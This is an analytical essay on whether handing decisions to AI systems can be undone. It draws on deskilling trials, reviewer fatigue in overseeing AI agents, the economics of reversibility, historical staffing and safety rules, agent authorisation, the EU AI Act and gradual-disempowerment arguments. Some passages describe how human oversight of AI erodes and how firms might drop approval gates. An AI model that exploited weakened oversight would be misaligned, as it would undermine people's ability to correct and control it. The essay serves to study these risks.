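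Examinations with the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the unaided rate before the software was introduced, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse. The low figure also fits the simpler explanation that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

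The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the software, with it, and after its removal. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the levels in the table aren't directly comparable between the studies.

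| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, later | When the later figure dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While they still used AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the removal of AI |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the removal of AI |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a slight gain (an odds ratio between 0.76 and 1.12, where 1 means no change). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their trial has weaknesses too. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so improvement with experience could have hidden a loss, and three of the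 less experienced doctors did at most 25 examinations in the last phase.

In both studies, the doctors held the instrument and made the decisions throughout, so neither shows what happens to people who stop doing the work. If a hospital let a machine do its colonoscopies for five years, its doctors would be badly out of practice, and some would have retired without training anyone. Restoring the work would therefore probably be much harder than either study can show.

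### Supervision that wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI agent damages the skills that oversight requires, even while people are still approving everything the agent does. They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the ironies of automation, in which a machine takes over the routine cases and leaves a person with the rare, difficult ones and less practice for handling them. People who review an agent's work also look for evidence and weigh alternatives less often, so they get worse at judging what it proposes.

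Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop could make this worse. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. Tired reviewers tend to approve plans that read well, so training may reward plans more for being easy to skim than for being correct. Better-sounding plans would then get even less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues haven't measured this loop, and much of their evidence for the loss of skill is also indirect, such as programmers' own accounts of losing attention and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

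They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when learning how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since its doctors had no clear lasting loss. But those doctors had kept using their hands and eyes, and a manager who approves an agent's plans may not practise the underlying work at all.

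If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the cost of restoring people's abilities starts to rise when a firm installs a supervised system, perhaps years before any handoff. By the time the firm removes the approval gate, the reviewers may already be poor substitutes for the software. That would strengthen premise 3. It would also make an early rule useful, such as one requiring people to keep in practice from the start.

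Their remedies include regular work without AI and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. A reviewer who misses too many would get a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff.

Firms have reasons to underinvest in practice that maintains human skill. *Managing the Human Fallback (2026)* models a firm that decides how much human skill to keep for the moments when AI falls short. As AI improves, those moments become rarer, but they are when skill is most valuable. Workers can also leave, so a firm that pays for practice may end up training a competitor's staff. The paper cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders already saw skills declining and more than 60% expected this to become a real threat within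 three to five years. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI, which costs almost nothing and preserves at least part of the skill.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Keeping a way back usually costs money now, while the benefit comes only if something goes wrong. Let c be the extra cost of a reversible design, p the chance that the organisation will regret the handoff, R₀ the reversal cost with an ordinary design and R₁ the reversal cost with the reversible one. The extra spending pays if

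c < p × (R₀ − R₁)

Suppose a company can spend an extra $0.5 million to keep its old review screens working and a few employees practiced in using them. This would cut the cost of going back from $12 million to $3 million. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will regret the handoff and go back, the expected saving is 0.1 × (12 − 3) = $0.9 million, so the spending is worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if that chance were below about 5.6% (0.5 ÷ 9).

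The formula relies on several assumptions:

- **The company would really go back.** If living with the bad system would cost only $8 million, the company would never pay $12 million to escape it. The saving is then 0.1 × (8 − 3) = $0.5 million, and the reversible design only breaks even.
- **Regret comes soon.** At 8% interest, $0.9 million is worth about $0.61 million today if regret comes after five years, but only $0.42 million if it comes after ten.
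- **The company notices the problem.** Approval fatigue, or the departure of everyone who could recognise a bad decision, may mean that nobody does. A way back that nobody knows to use is worth nothing.
- **The design keeps working.** Skills need practice every year, so c has to include all the later payments.
- **The company counts everyone's losses.** A shop that wrongly refuses refunds harms customers as well as itself, and leaving them out of the sum makes the way back look less valuable than it is.

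The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because staying able to return to human control may cost as much as the handoff saves. Washington's metro can return to manual driving at once because it pays an operator on every train, and those wages are a large part of what a driverless metro saves. Similarly, a refund desk that kept all its clerks and gave them enough work to stay in practice would have little reason to automate.

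Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that keeping a choice open can have value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out. They considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards, when people might later learn more about its worth. Waiting preserves the chance to act on what they learn. Economists call this gain option value, or quasi-option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

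The same reasoning applies to a company that could hand over some work now or wait a year. Suppose the handoff earns $0.5 million in the first year. There is a 90% chance that the system proves sound, in which case the handoff earns another $1.5 million afterwards. If the system proves bad, the company pays the reversal cost and earns nothing more. If the company waits, it learns from other firms whether the system is sound and hands over the work only if it is.

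| Choice (figures in $ million) | First year | Later, if sound (90%) | Later, if bad (10%) | Extra design cost | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand off now, ordinary design | 0.5 | 1.5 | −12 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Hand off now, reversible design | 0.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |

Handing off immediately with the ordinary design has a positive expected total, but waiting is worth $0.7 million more. That advantage depends on information arriving while the company waits. If every firm waits for the others, nobody learns anything, and the reversible design becomes the best of the three options because it lets a company learn from its own experience at a tolerable price. Competition can also make waiting expensive, for instance if the firms that move first take the customers.

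Making a handoff reversible can also make it happen sooner. In the example, the ordinary design has an expected reversal cost of 0.1 × $12 million = $1.2 million. The reversible design costs $0.5 million + 0.1 × $3 million = $0.8 million. A company that expected to gain $1 million from the handoff would refuse it with the first design and accept it with the second. A regulator who requires handoffs to be reversible should therefore expect more of them, though each would be easier to undo.

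## When an early rule binds

A regulator who wants handoffs to be reversible also has to decide when to require reversibility. According to premise 4, the requirement should come at installation, because later rules mostly don't bind. Much of the premise's appeal comes from two 1980 arguments about technology in general.

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technique. After that, their choices become fixed in equipment, investments and habits. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes the passage to explain why she studied the US Senate's early hearings on AI oversight, where most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. One of Winner's cases was a tomato harvester that University of California researchers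 developed. It let large farms pick their crop with few workers, and by the time an organisation of farm workers sued over the use of public money, the tomato industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* describes a further difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. Like Winner's claim, the dilemma is a reason to make rules early, but it is also a reason to distrust them, since whoever writes them doesn't yet know the technology's effects. Collingridge recommended designs whose mistakes people can correct cheaply, for reasons close to the option value of being able to reverse a decision. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

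Neither argument shows that an early rule will last. A track width lasts because every train has to fit it, but a written rule has no such support unless something else provides it.

### A test for binding

An old rule still binds if the people it covers would now act differently without it and it still stops them from doing so. Suppose a shop's insurer requires a clerk to approve every refund above $50. Five years later, the rule still binds if the shop would otherwise issue some of those refunds without a clerk's approval and the rule still prevents it.

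- If the shop would keep its clerk anyway, because customers like her, the rule doesn't bind.
- If the shop wants to automate large refunds and its software splits an $80 refund into two of $40, the rule exists but stops nothing.
- If the shop wants to automate large refunds and still pays the clerk, the rule binds.

Nobody can observe what the shop would do without the rule, so the evidence is indirect. It includes what the shop asks its insurer for, how much it would save, and what similar shops do where no such rule applies.

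Rules also differ in what keeps them in place:

| What holds the rule | At the refund desk | How it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The payment connection rejects refunds above $50 without a code that only the clerk has | Someone reprograms or replaces the connection, or shares the code |
| Law or contract | A statute or an insurance policy requires the clerk | Legislators repeal it, or the parties renegotiate |
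| Interests | Clerks or customers would lose if the rule went, and they have the power to defend it | They leave, change their minds or accept payment |

### New York's subway crews

By the 1930s New York's whole subway ran with two-person crews, a driver and a conductor who opens the doors, and most of it still does. According to Workers World, a socialist newspaper, the transit agency and the Transport Workers Union agreed in 1994 that drivers could work alone only outside rush hours and on trains shorter than 300 feet, about four cars.

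The subway's equipment then changed, but the union agreement still required conductors on the L line. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, began installing signals on the line in the early 2000s that let trains drive and stop themselves. It also put cameras on the platforms so that a driver could see the whole train, and bought trains with automatic announcements. *Impeding Progress, Costing Riders*, by the Effective Transit Alliance, which campaigns for trains run by a driver alone, reports that the MTA tried them on the L in 2005. An arbitrator ordered the conductors back that August and ruled against the plan again in February 2006, because it broke the union agreement (Newman (2006)). When the L later switched to automatic driving, its drivers were aboard "in a supervisory capacity" (Vantuono, *MTA L Line trains go to full CBTC*).

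The case shows whether a staffing rule can survive once the equipment no longer requires the staff. Removing the conductor wouldn't hand control to an autonomous system, though, because the driver would take over the doors.

The MTA came close to negotiating its way out of the rule. By late 2008 the union had tentatively agreed to one-person crews on the L and 7 lines in return for concessions that included a $2 premium for drivers, according to the Empire Center, a think tank. The MTA was modernising both lines with that change in mind, Railway Age noted. During arbitration the MTA withdrew the request, hoping that the union would give way on health-care contributions instead. The arbitrators found "no evidence" of such a trade. Grynbaum (2009) reported that the agency would have to wait until at least 2012, and both lines still have conductors.

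In 2025 the state legislature tried to make the practice permanent with a bill requiring a conductor on nearly every train. The bill passed 144 to 0 in one chamber and 57 to 2 in the other. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on December 19, arguing that it would cost up to $10 million a year and limit what the MTA could gain from its new trains and signals (Lassen (2025), in *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*). The veto did not remove any conductors. John Chiarello, president of the union's local branch, pointed out that the contract already stops the MTA from expanding one-person operation on its own.

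The sums involved also show that the contract was what kept conductors on most trains. The $10 million was roughly the price of extending conductors to the few services without them, which Streetsblog New York City's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* lists as the shuttles and some trains on the A, G, M and 5 lines. In the Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways*, the Citizens Budget Commission's president estimates that removing conductors elsewhere could save over $440 million a year as they retire or change jobs. That looks high beside City Journal's figure of about $300 million, including benefits, for all 3,155 conductors in 2017. Either amount would give the MTA a strong reason to remove them.

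Other cities show what the MTA might do without the rule. Researchers at New York University examined more than 400 transit lines worldwide and found two operators on only 6% of them, according to the Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*. The researchers chose the 36 cities in the sample, which includes both subways and commuter railways. The union's international president, John Samuelsen, replied that New York is a special case, a claim the researchers disputed in Pedestrian Observations' *New York Isn't Special* (2025). The Effective Transit Alliance counts eight metros that carry more passengers than New York's, and none of them requires two-person crews.

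The 2026 contract talks haven't changed this. In the previous round, the MTA asked to run trains without conductors and the union refused, according to TWU Local 100's *Leadership Discusses Record-High $870 Million Contract With Members Across the Transit System*. The new talks began on April 9, 36 days before the old contract expired. In November the two sides reached a tentative deal with raises of 4% and 4.5% over two years, but the local's executive committee rejected it on November 20. Union sources attributed the rejection to tougher absenteeism penalties, not crew size (The Chief, *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee*, 2026). There was still no settlement on November 25. Samuelsen reminded the local that month that any deal also needs his written approval (The Chief, *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions*,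 2026).

Delay helps the union on this point, because New York's labour law for public employees keeps the terms of an expired contract in force until the parties agree on new ones. The union can therefore keep the existing terms by refusing the changes the MTA wants.

The legislature also tried again in June 2026, when both houses passed a new bill that then needed Hochul's signature (Stark-Miller (2026), in *Subway staffing*). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026) would require a conductor on every train "except where it is currently permissible" to run without one. Opponents warn in Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) that it could waste much of the $10.4 billion that the MTA's last two capital programmes set aside for modern signals.

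Premise 4 holds for this rule, which came before the new signals and still binds. But the signals work against the rule by increasing what the MTA would gain from dropping conductors, which also increases what the union can ask for in return for agreeing. The rule lasts because people whose jobs depend on it can refuse to give it up.

### Petrol pumps in New Jersey

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, when it was a novelty. A station owner in Hackensack had started letting drivers fill their own tanks at a lower price, and competing owners persuaded the legislature to outlaw it, officially because of the fire risk. The ban remains, although drivers elsewhere have filled their own tanks for decades without frequent fires.

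New Jersey drivers could pump their own petrol as easily as anyone else, and many stations would like to let them. In 2022, short of workers, the state's association of petrol retailers backed a bill to allow self-service alongside attendants. The bill failed. Station owners had originally asked for the ban on self-service, but by then voters were defending it. In a Rutgers-Eagleton poll that year, 73% of residents said they preferred having someone else pump their petrol.

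Oregon, which adopted a similar ban in 1951, shows what happens when that support weakens. The state first let drivers in rural counties fill their own tanks at night, then suspended the ban during emergencies, and ended it in August 2023. Stations in the more populous counties must still staff at least half of their pumps. Both states adopted their bans early and had the same equipment, so timing can't explain why only New Jersey's ban survived.

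### Email's missing check

The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, the 1982 standard that still carries email, let senders put any address in the "from" line. The network linked a modest number of institutions at the time, and their users largely trusted one another. By the time criminals were sending mail in the name of banks, millions of servers relied on the standard, so nobody could replace it in one step.

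Engineers added checks to email that old servers could ignore. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM attaches a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC, which a group of large companies published in 2012, checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender address the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner say how receiving providers should handle mail that fails. Many senders ignored all three for years, because spam sent in their name mostly harmed other people.

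In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use three email authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google defined bulk senders as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. The two companies could delay or reject mail that failed. Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, and Microsoft introduced similar requirements in 2025.

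This late rule binds by the test above. Many bulk senders had skipped the checks while they were voluntary, and they adopted them when refusal meant losing access to Gmail. But the checks are meant only to verify that a message comes from the domain it names, and a fraudster can still register a new domain and authenticate mail from it.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In December 1960, members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded in some places by a single American sentry. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons stationed there. The locks prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The order came late by premise 4's standard, because the United States had already deployed thousands of weapons.

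It worked because one government designed the weapons, owned them and commanded their guards, so the president didn't have to persuade thousands of firms. Even so, the air force's Strategic Air Command feared that codes might delay a launch in wartime, and its bombers' weapons did not get code locks until the 1970s.

Operators can also weaken a rule that is built into equipment. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles, which had a separate locking system, set to eight zeros until 1977. The air force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair is right, the commanders followed the order but removed its effect.

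The test for binding works poorly here because almost no officer would launch a weapon without orders, even if nothing stopped him. The locks are there for the rare officer who would, so a decade in which they prevent nothing doesn't show that they are useless. A rule against an AI agent's rarest and worst actions would be just as hard to judge from its record.

### What the late rules had in common

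| History | When the equipment came | When the rule came | What holds the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York crews | New signals from the early 2000s | Contract limit in 1994 | Contract, union, and a law that favours existing terms |
| New Jersey petrol | Self-service in the 1940s | 1949 | Law, and drivers who like the service |
| Email checks | 1982 | Standards from the 2000s, enforcement from 2024 | A few providers that can reject mail |
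| Weapon locks | 1940s and 1950s | 1962 | The device, and a president who controls the weapons |

In both late cases, a few parties could refuse access to something that everyone else needed. A little arithmetic shows why their number matters. Suppose a sender's mail is worth v dollars a year, a provider handles a share s of its recipients, and adding the checks costs c. If the provider rejects unauthenticated mail, the sender complies when

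s × v > c

Suppose a sender's mail is worth $10,000 a year and the required checks cost it $500. If a provider with 30% of the recipients refuses unchecked mail, the sender stands to lose $3,000 and complies, but if the provider has only 2%, the sender stands to lose $200 and ignores the rule. Fifty such small providers could enforce the rule together, but each would lose legitimate mail by acting alone. A late rule then faces the same coordination problem that keeps people locked in to a technology.

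The rules were also cheap to add to existing equipment. Weapons and mail servers kept working with the new checks attached, whereas a late rule requiring a wider railway gauge would mean laying new track. The parties with the power to refuse the rules wanted them, because Google had to deal with spam and Kennedy with the risk of an unauthorised explosion.

Four well-known cases can't show how often early or late rules succeed. People remember New Jersey's ban because it survived, and nobody tracks the rules from 1949 that have been forgotten. But premise 4 is a general claim, and it is weakened if early rules can lapse, as in Oregon, and late ones can bind.

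### Permissions and identities for agents

Like email, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) launched without a standard way for a server to check who was contacting it over the internet, but MCP added one much sooner. Its first version came out in November 2024, and a March 2025 revision added a method based on OAuth, the system behind "sign in with" buttons. The user logs in once, and the agent gets a token, a temporary key that can allow some operations and not others. For example, a refund server could give an agent a token for looking up orders but not for sending money. A June 2025 revision made it harder to reuse a token from one server at another.

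The 2025 revisions left authorisation optional. In July 2025 the security firm Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without a login. That count predates most of the protocol's growth, and listing tools is less serious than running them. Still, the situation resembles the years when email's checks existed but many senders ignored them.

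The makers of the main AI applications could act as Google did. If Claude and ChatGPT refused to connect to servers without authorisation, most server owners would comply. That would control which software may use an account, but it wouldn't ensure that a person had agreed to a particular refund. The application makers could also block certain calls until a person approves them. They have less reason to do so, because they compete to sell agents that interrupt people less, whereas email providers all wanted less spam. A shop could also avoid these applications by running an open-weight model with its own software.

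Chan and colleagues propose more general infrastructure. Identity binding would link an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could reveal it only when someone has a legal claim. Certification would verify facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy its owner has authorised, and an agent ID would carry this information. Oversight layers would let people intervene in an agent's actions, and rollbacks would undo those actions.

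These proposals depend on other people's cooperation to very different degrees. Chan and colleagues note that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, while oversight layers and rollbacks help even when few organisations adopt them. A shop that holds each refund for 24 hours before sending the money has a rollback that works whatever its competitors do. But because the rollback needs no gatekeeper, nobody outside the shop can stop it from cutting the delay to zero.

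An ID system for AI agents could make later rules enforceable. Chan and colleagues compare certification with the warnings that browsers show for websites without a secure connection. If a bank or card network accepted payments only from agents whose certificates named an accountable owner and an authorised limit, it could lower that limit years after the agents came into use. Building the ID system early may therefore matter more than choosing the limit early. However, people can strip identifying data from a message. The system can also speed up the transfer of control by making other firms more willing to deal with autonomous agents.

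### Europe's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets an early rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help run critical infrastructure, to design them so that a person can understand their limits, recognise the tendency to trust them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. An AI system that handles refunds would normally fall outside these requirements.

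Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. A system that acts alone while a trained person watches and can stop it could comply, so the article often wouldn't prevent a handoff of control to autonomous systems. It is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though law-enforcement and border authorities can be exempt.

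The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. It now starts on December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. The rule came early in the spread of autonomous systems, but lawmakers delayed it before it bound anyone. New York's contract had a union that gained from refusing changes, whereas the people Article 14 protects, such as job applicants, are scattered and rarely know which software assessed them.

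The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duty begins, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The postponement therefore gives companies another 16 months to install systems that can escape the duty. Removing an approval gate might count as a significant change, but a company would have a motive to argue that it had only changed a setting. Lawmakers could have applied the duty to systems already installed, but they wrote this exemption instead, which makes premise 4 partly self-fulfilling.

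### Autonomous weapons

The United States adopted its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most proposed autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

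The department that wants the weapons also writes the rule and can change it, and no outside party has a power to refuse like that of New York's union. The directive may still bind individual programmes, since officers who want to skip the review need someone senior to agree. But it would not stop a department whose leaders had decided that human judgement took too long.

An international agreement could set an early binding rule. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva had agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

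Governments used the same treaty framework in 1995 to ban lasers designed to permanently blind people, before armies had come to rely on them. The ban has largely held, though many armies may not have wanted the weapon anyway. Autonomous weapons are much more attractive, and governments already use drones and missiles that could work with or without a person's approval. An inspector can't tell from the outside which way they are operating. Locks would also be harder to require on drones than on nuclear weapons, which had one owner who could order them. Many countries and companies make drones, often with ordinary commercial parts, so there are few gatekeepers who could help enforce a rule.

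### Rules that preserve a poor check

An early rule that binds may keep a poor form of oversight in place. In 1865 Britain required a person to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any steam-powered road vehicle, carrying a red flag. The rule addressed a real danger, since the engines were heavy and frightened horses. Parliament relaxed it in 1878 but didn't exempt light vehicles until 1896, when they could already travel much faster than a person could walk.

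For AI agents, the equivalent would be a law requiring a person to approve every command. If lawmakers had passed one before auto mode existed, coding agents would still rely on permission prompts, which stopped far fewer dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment than the classifier did. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that computing has mature ways to control programs whose behaviour someone specified in advance, but nothing comparable for software that works out its own course of action. He describes oversight as a problem of allocating people's attention rather than issuing commands. If he is right, any detailed rule written now will probably describe a method that engineers later improve on.

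A rule that kept drivers in the cabs of self-driving trains would preserve their jobs but little of their judgement. Steve Downs, a New York driver and union member, predicted in Labor Notes' *Subway Automation Threatens Jobs and Safety* that under automation his job would be to "stay awake and push a button every 20 seconds". Yet Washington's metro could go back to manual driving after its 2009 crash because it still had drivers in its cabs. A driver kept by such a rule can be a poor supervisor but a valuable fallback, so whoever writes the rule has to know which role they want the driver for.

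Lawmakers can also keep repeating an old justification for a rule. New York's 2026 bill still includes the claim that rush-hour trains carry over 10,000 passengers each. The Effective Transit Alliance had called that figure a more than fivefold overestimate when it appeared in the previous bill. The largest trains hold about 2,400 passengers.

A rule can leave room for better methods by specifying the result instead. For example, it could require a refund desk to catch at least 90% of planted fraudulent claims, whether clerks, software or both do the checking. Such a rule is harder to enforce than one about staff. Anyone on a platform can see whether a train has a conductor, but measuring a catch rate requires test cases, access to the system and an inspector the shop can't fool. The rule also lets software take over as soon as it passes the test, so it protects customers from bad refunds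 but does nothing to keep people in control of refunds.

Another answer is to make the rule easy to revise, but this also makes it easy to weaken, so it matters what happens if no one acts. If an approval requirement expires after five years unless legislators renew it, the companies that dislike it only need to prevent a vote. If it continues until a regulator finds that another check works better, the companies have to produce the evidence. New York's labour law also puts the burden on the side that wants change, and it has kept conductors on the L train for two decades after the MTA first tried to remove them.

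## What many small handoffs add up to in the long run

A shop that lets software decide its refunds gives up a small decision that hardly anyone else depends on. People who worry about gradual disempowerment ask what would happen if most organisations, including governments and armies, handed most of their decisions to software. The four premises describe a single organisation that installs equipment, hands off decisions sooner because of it, finds the handoff hard to undo, and escapes rules that come late. Even if all four held in every sector, they would not by themselves show that humanity as a whole had lost control, or had lost it permanently.

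### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of that further argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their scenario, no AI system seizes power and nobody plans the outcome. They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but mostly because these systems can't run without people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that relies on oil revenue needs its citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

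The argument has six claims, which depend on different things:

| Claim | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this | The historical record |
| 2. People keep them that way by deliberate acts and by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers | The historical record |
| 3. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken | Handoffs on a large scale, driven mainly by competition |
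| 4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Competition |
| 5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to others, as when rich companies lobby governments | Links between money, politics and culture |
| 6. If all the systems drift together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes | A high cost of going back, for society as a whole |

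Kulveit and colleagues hardly mention the installed base. They expect firms to replace people because rivals that keep strict human oversight will fall behind, because copying an AI system is much cheaper than training an expert, and because regulators burden human labour more than software. Existing connections and agent software could speed up what claim 3 describes, but the argument would hold even if every firm had to build its systems from scratch, so it doesn't depend on premise 1 (shared equipment) or premise 2 (timing).

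The argument needs something like premise 3, because claim 6 describes a loss that people can't reverse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so the ability to go back shrinks before any handoff.

Their view of rules is more pessimistic than premise 4. They favour limits on what AI may decide or own, but call even early limits stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the harder firms will try to get round it, and a country that adopts it may fall behind countries that don't.

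People could lose some influence even before the handoffs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but the people in them express values that aren't really their own, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person still approves every step.

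### Two firms that would both rather go back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of every realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, since people may keep the right to decide and institutions that can change the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from delegation to permanence needs its own evidence. The Claude Code record, for example, supports only the first step.

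One way to lose the means of restoration is for each organisation to remain able to go back while none can afford to go back alone. Suppose two rival suppliers let software send price quotes without approval. If both had people approve the quotes, each would earn $6 million a year. Unapproved quotes contain mistakes that cost a firm $2 million a year more than it saves in wages. But a firm that quotes instantly while its rival takes a day wins customers, which adds $4 million to its profit and takes $5 million from the rival's. Putting the approval gate back costs nothing. The table gives each firm's profit in millions of dollars, with A's first:

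| | B brings people back | B stays autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **A brings people back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A stays autonomous** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both firms are now autonomous and earn 4 each, but both would prefer to go back together and earn 6. If A goes back alone, its profit falls to 1. If B goes back first, A earns 8 by staying autonomous and only 6 by following. So A does better by staying autonomous whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Premise 3 is true for the two firms together but false for each one alone, since either could undo its own handoff in a minute.

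A yearly charge of t million dollars on autonomous quoting, such as a tax or a higher insurance premium, can remove the trap. It cuts the 8 to 8 − t and the 4 to 4 − t.

- If t is more than 2, a firm no longer gains by breaking a joint return (8 − t is less than 6). The two firms still have to go back together, but once they have, neither wants to leave.
- If t is more than 3, each firm goes back whatever the other does (4 − t is less than 1).

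Each firm would also go back on its own if so few customers cared about speed that the faster firm gained less than $2 million and the slower one lost less than $2 million.

The two firms are also more likely to keep an agreement to go back if they compete year after year. Suppose each threatens to return to autonomy for good if the other cheats. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year (8 instead of 6) and loses 2 in every later year (4 instead of 6). Keeping the agreement pays if a firm values next year's money at least half as much as this year's, as almost any firm does. The threat works only if each firm can tell when the other has cheated, which is hard when a rival can cheat by changing a setting inside its own software.

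The researcher Tom Davidson relies on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that only a few governments and AI companies would have to cooperate, that they would deal with each other repeatedly, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them about where they were heading. His argument is convincing for a dozen leaders who watch each other closely, but much less so for thousands of suppliers, because a firm that punishes one cheat by switching to autonomous systems also hurts the honest ones.

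The example assumes that the firms pay for the mistakes. If customers paid instead, both firms might earn 7 with autonomous quotes and not want to go back, even if they could do so together. Customers or a government would then have to force them to. Autonomous quotes might also be better for everyone, which would leave no reason to go back. Davidson thinks that handing over decisions in general is likely to be better for everyone if AI systems reliably pursue human interests, and that keeping people in charge could then be a grave mistake.

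### A developer that would not pause alone

The closest real case concerns AI development rather than a handoff. The February 24, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. Anthropic also dropped an earlier commitment to pause under certain conditions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them. Anthropic warned in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

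Anthropic expected to end up with the 1 in the table. It had commercial reasons to see its position that way, and GovAI's first reaction to the change was rather negative. However, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to match rivals' safeguards if they were more effective and it could adopt them at similar cost. A conditional promise like this can hold an agreement together once someone else acts first. Anthropic also kept the separate section of industry-wide recommendations in the July version.

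### Resistance and differences between countries

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios portray people as too passive. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback loop makes matters worse. But people who lose work or freedom tend to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters fought for limits on AI in 2023.

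Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. He thinks the reaction to the prospect of very powerful AI could be strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

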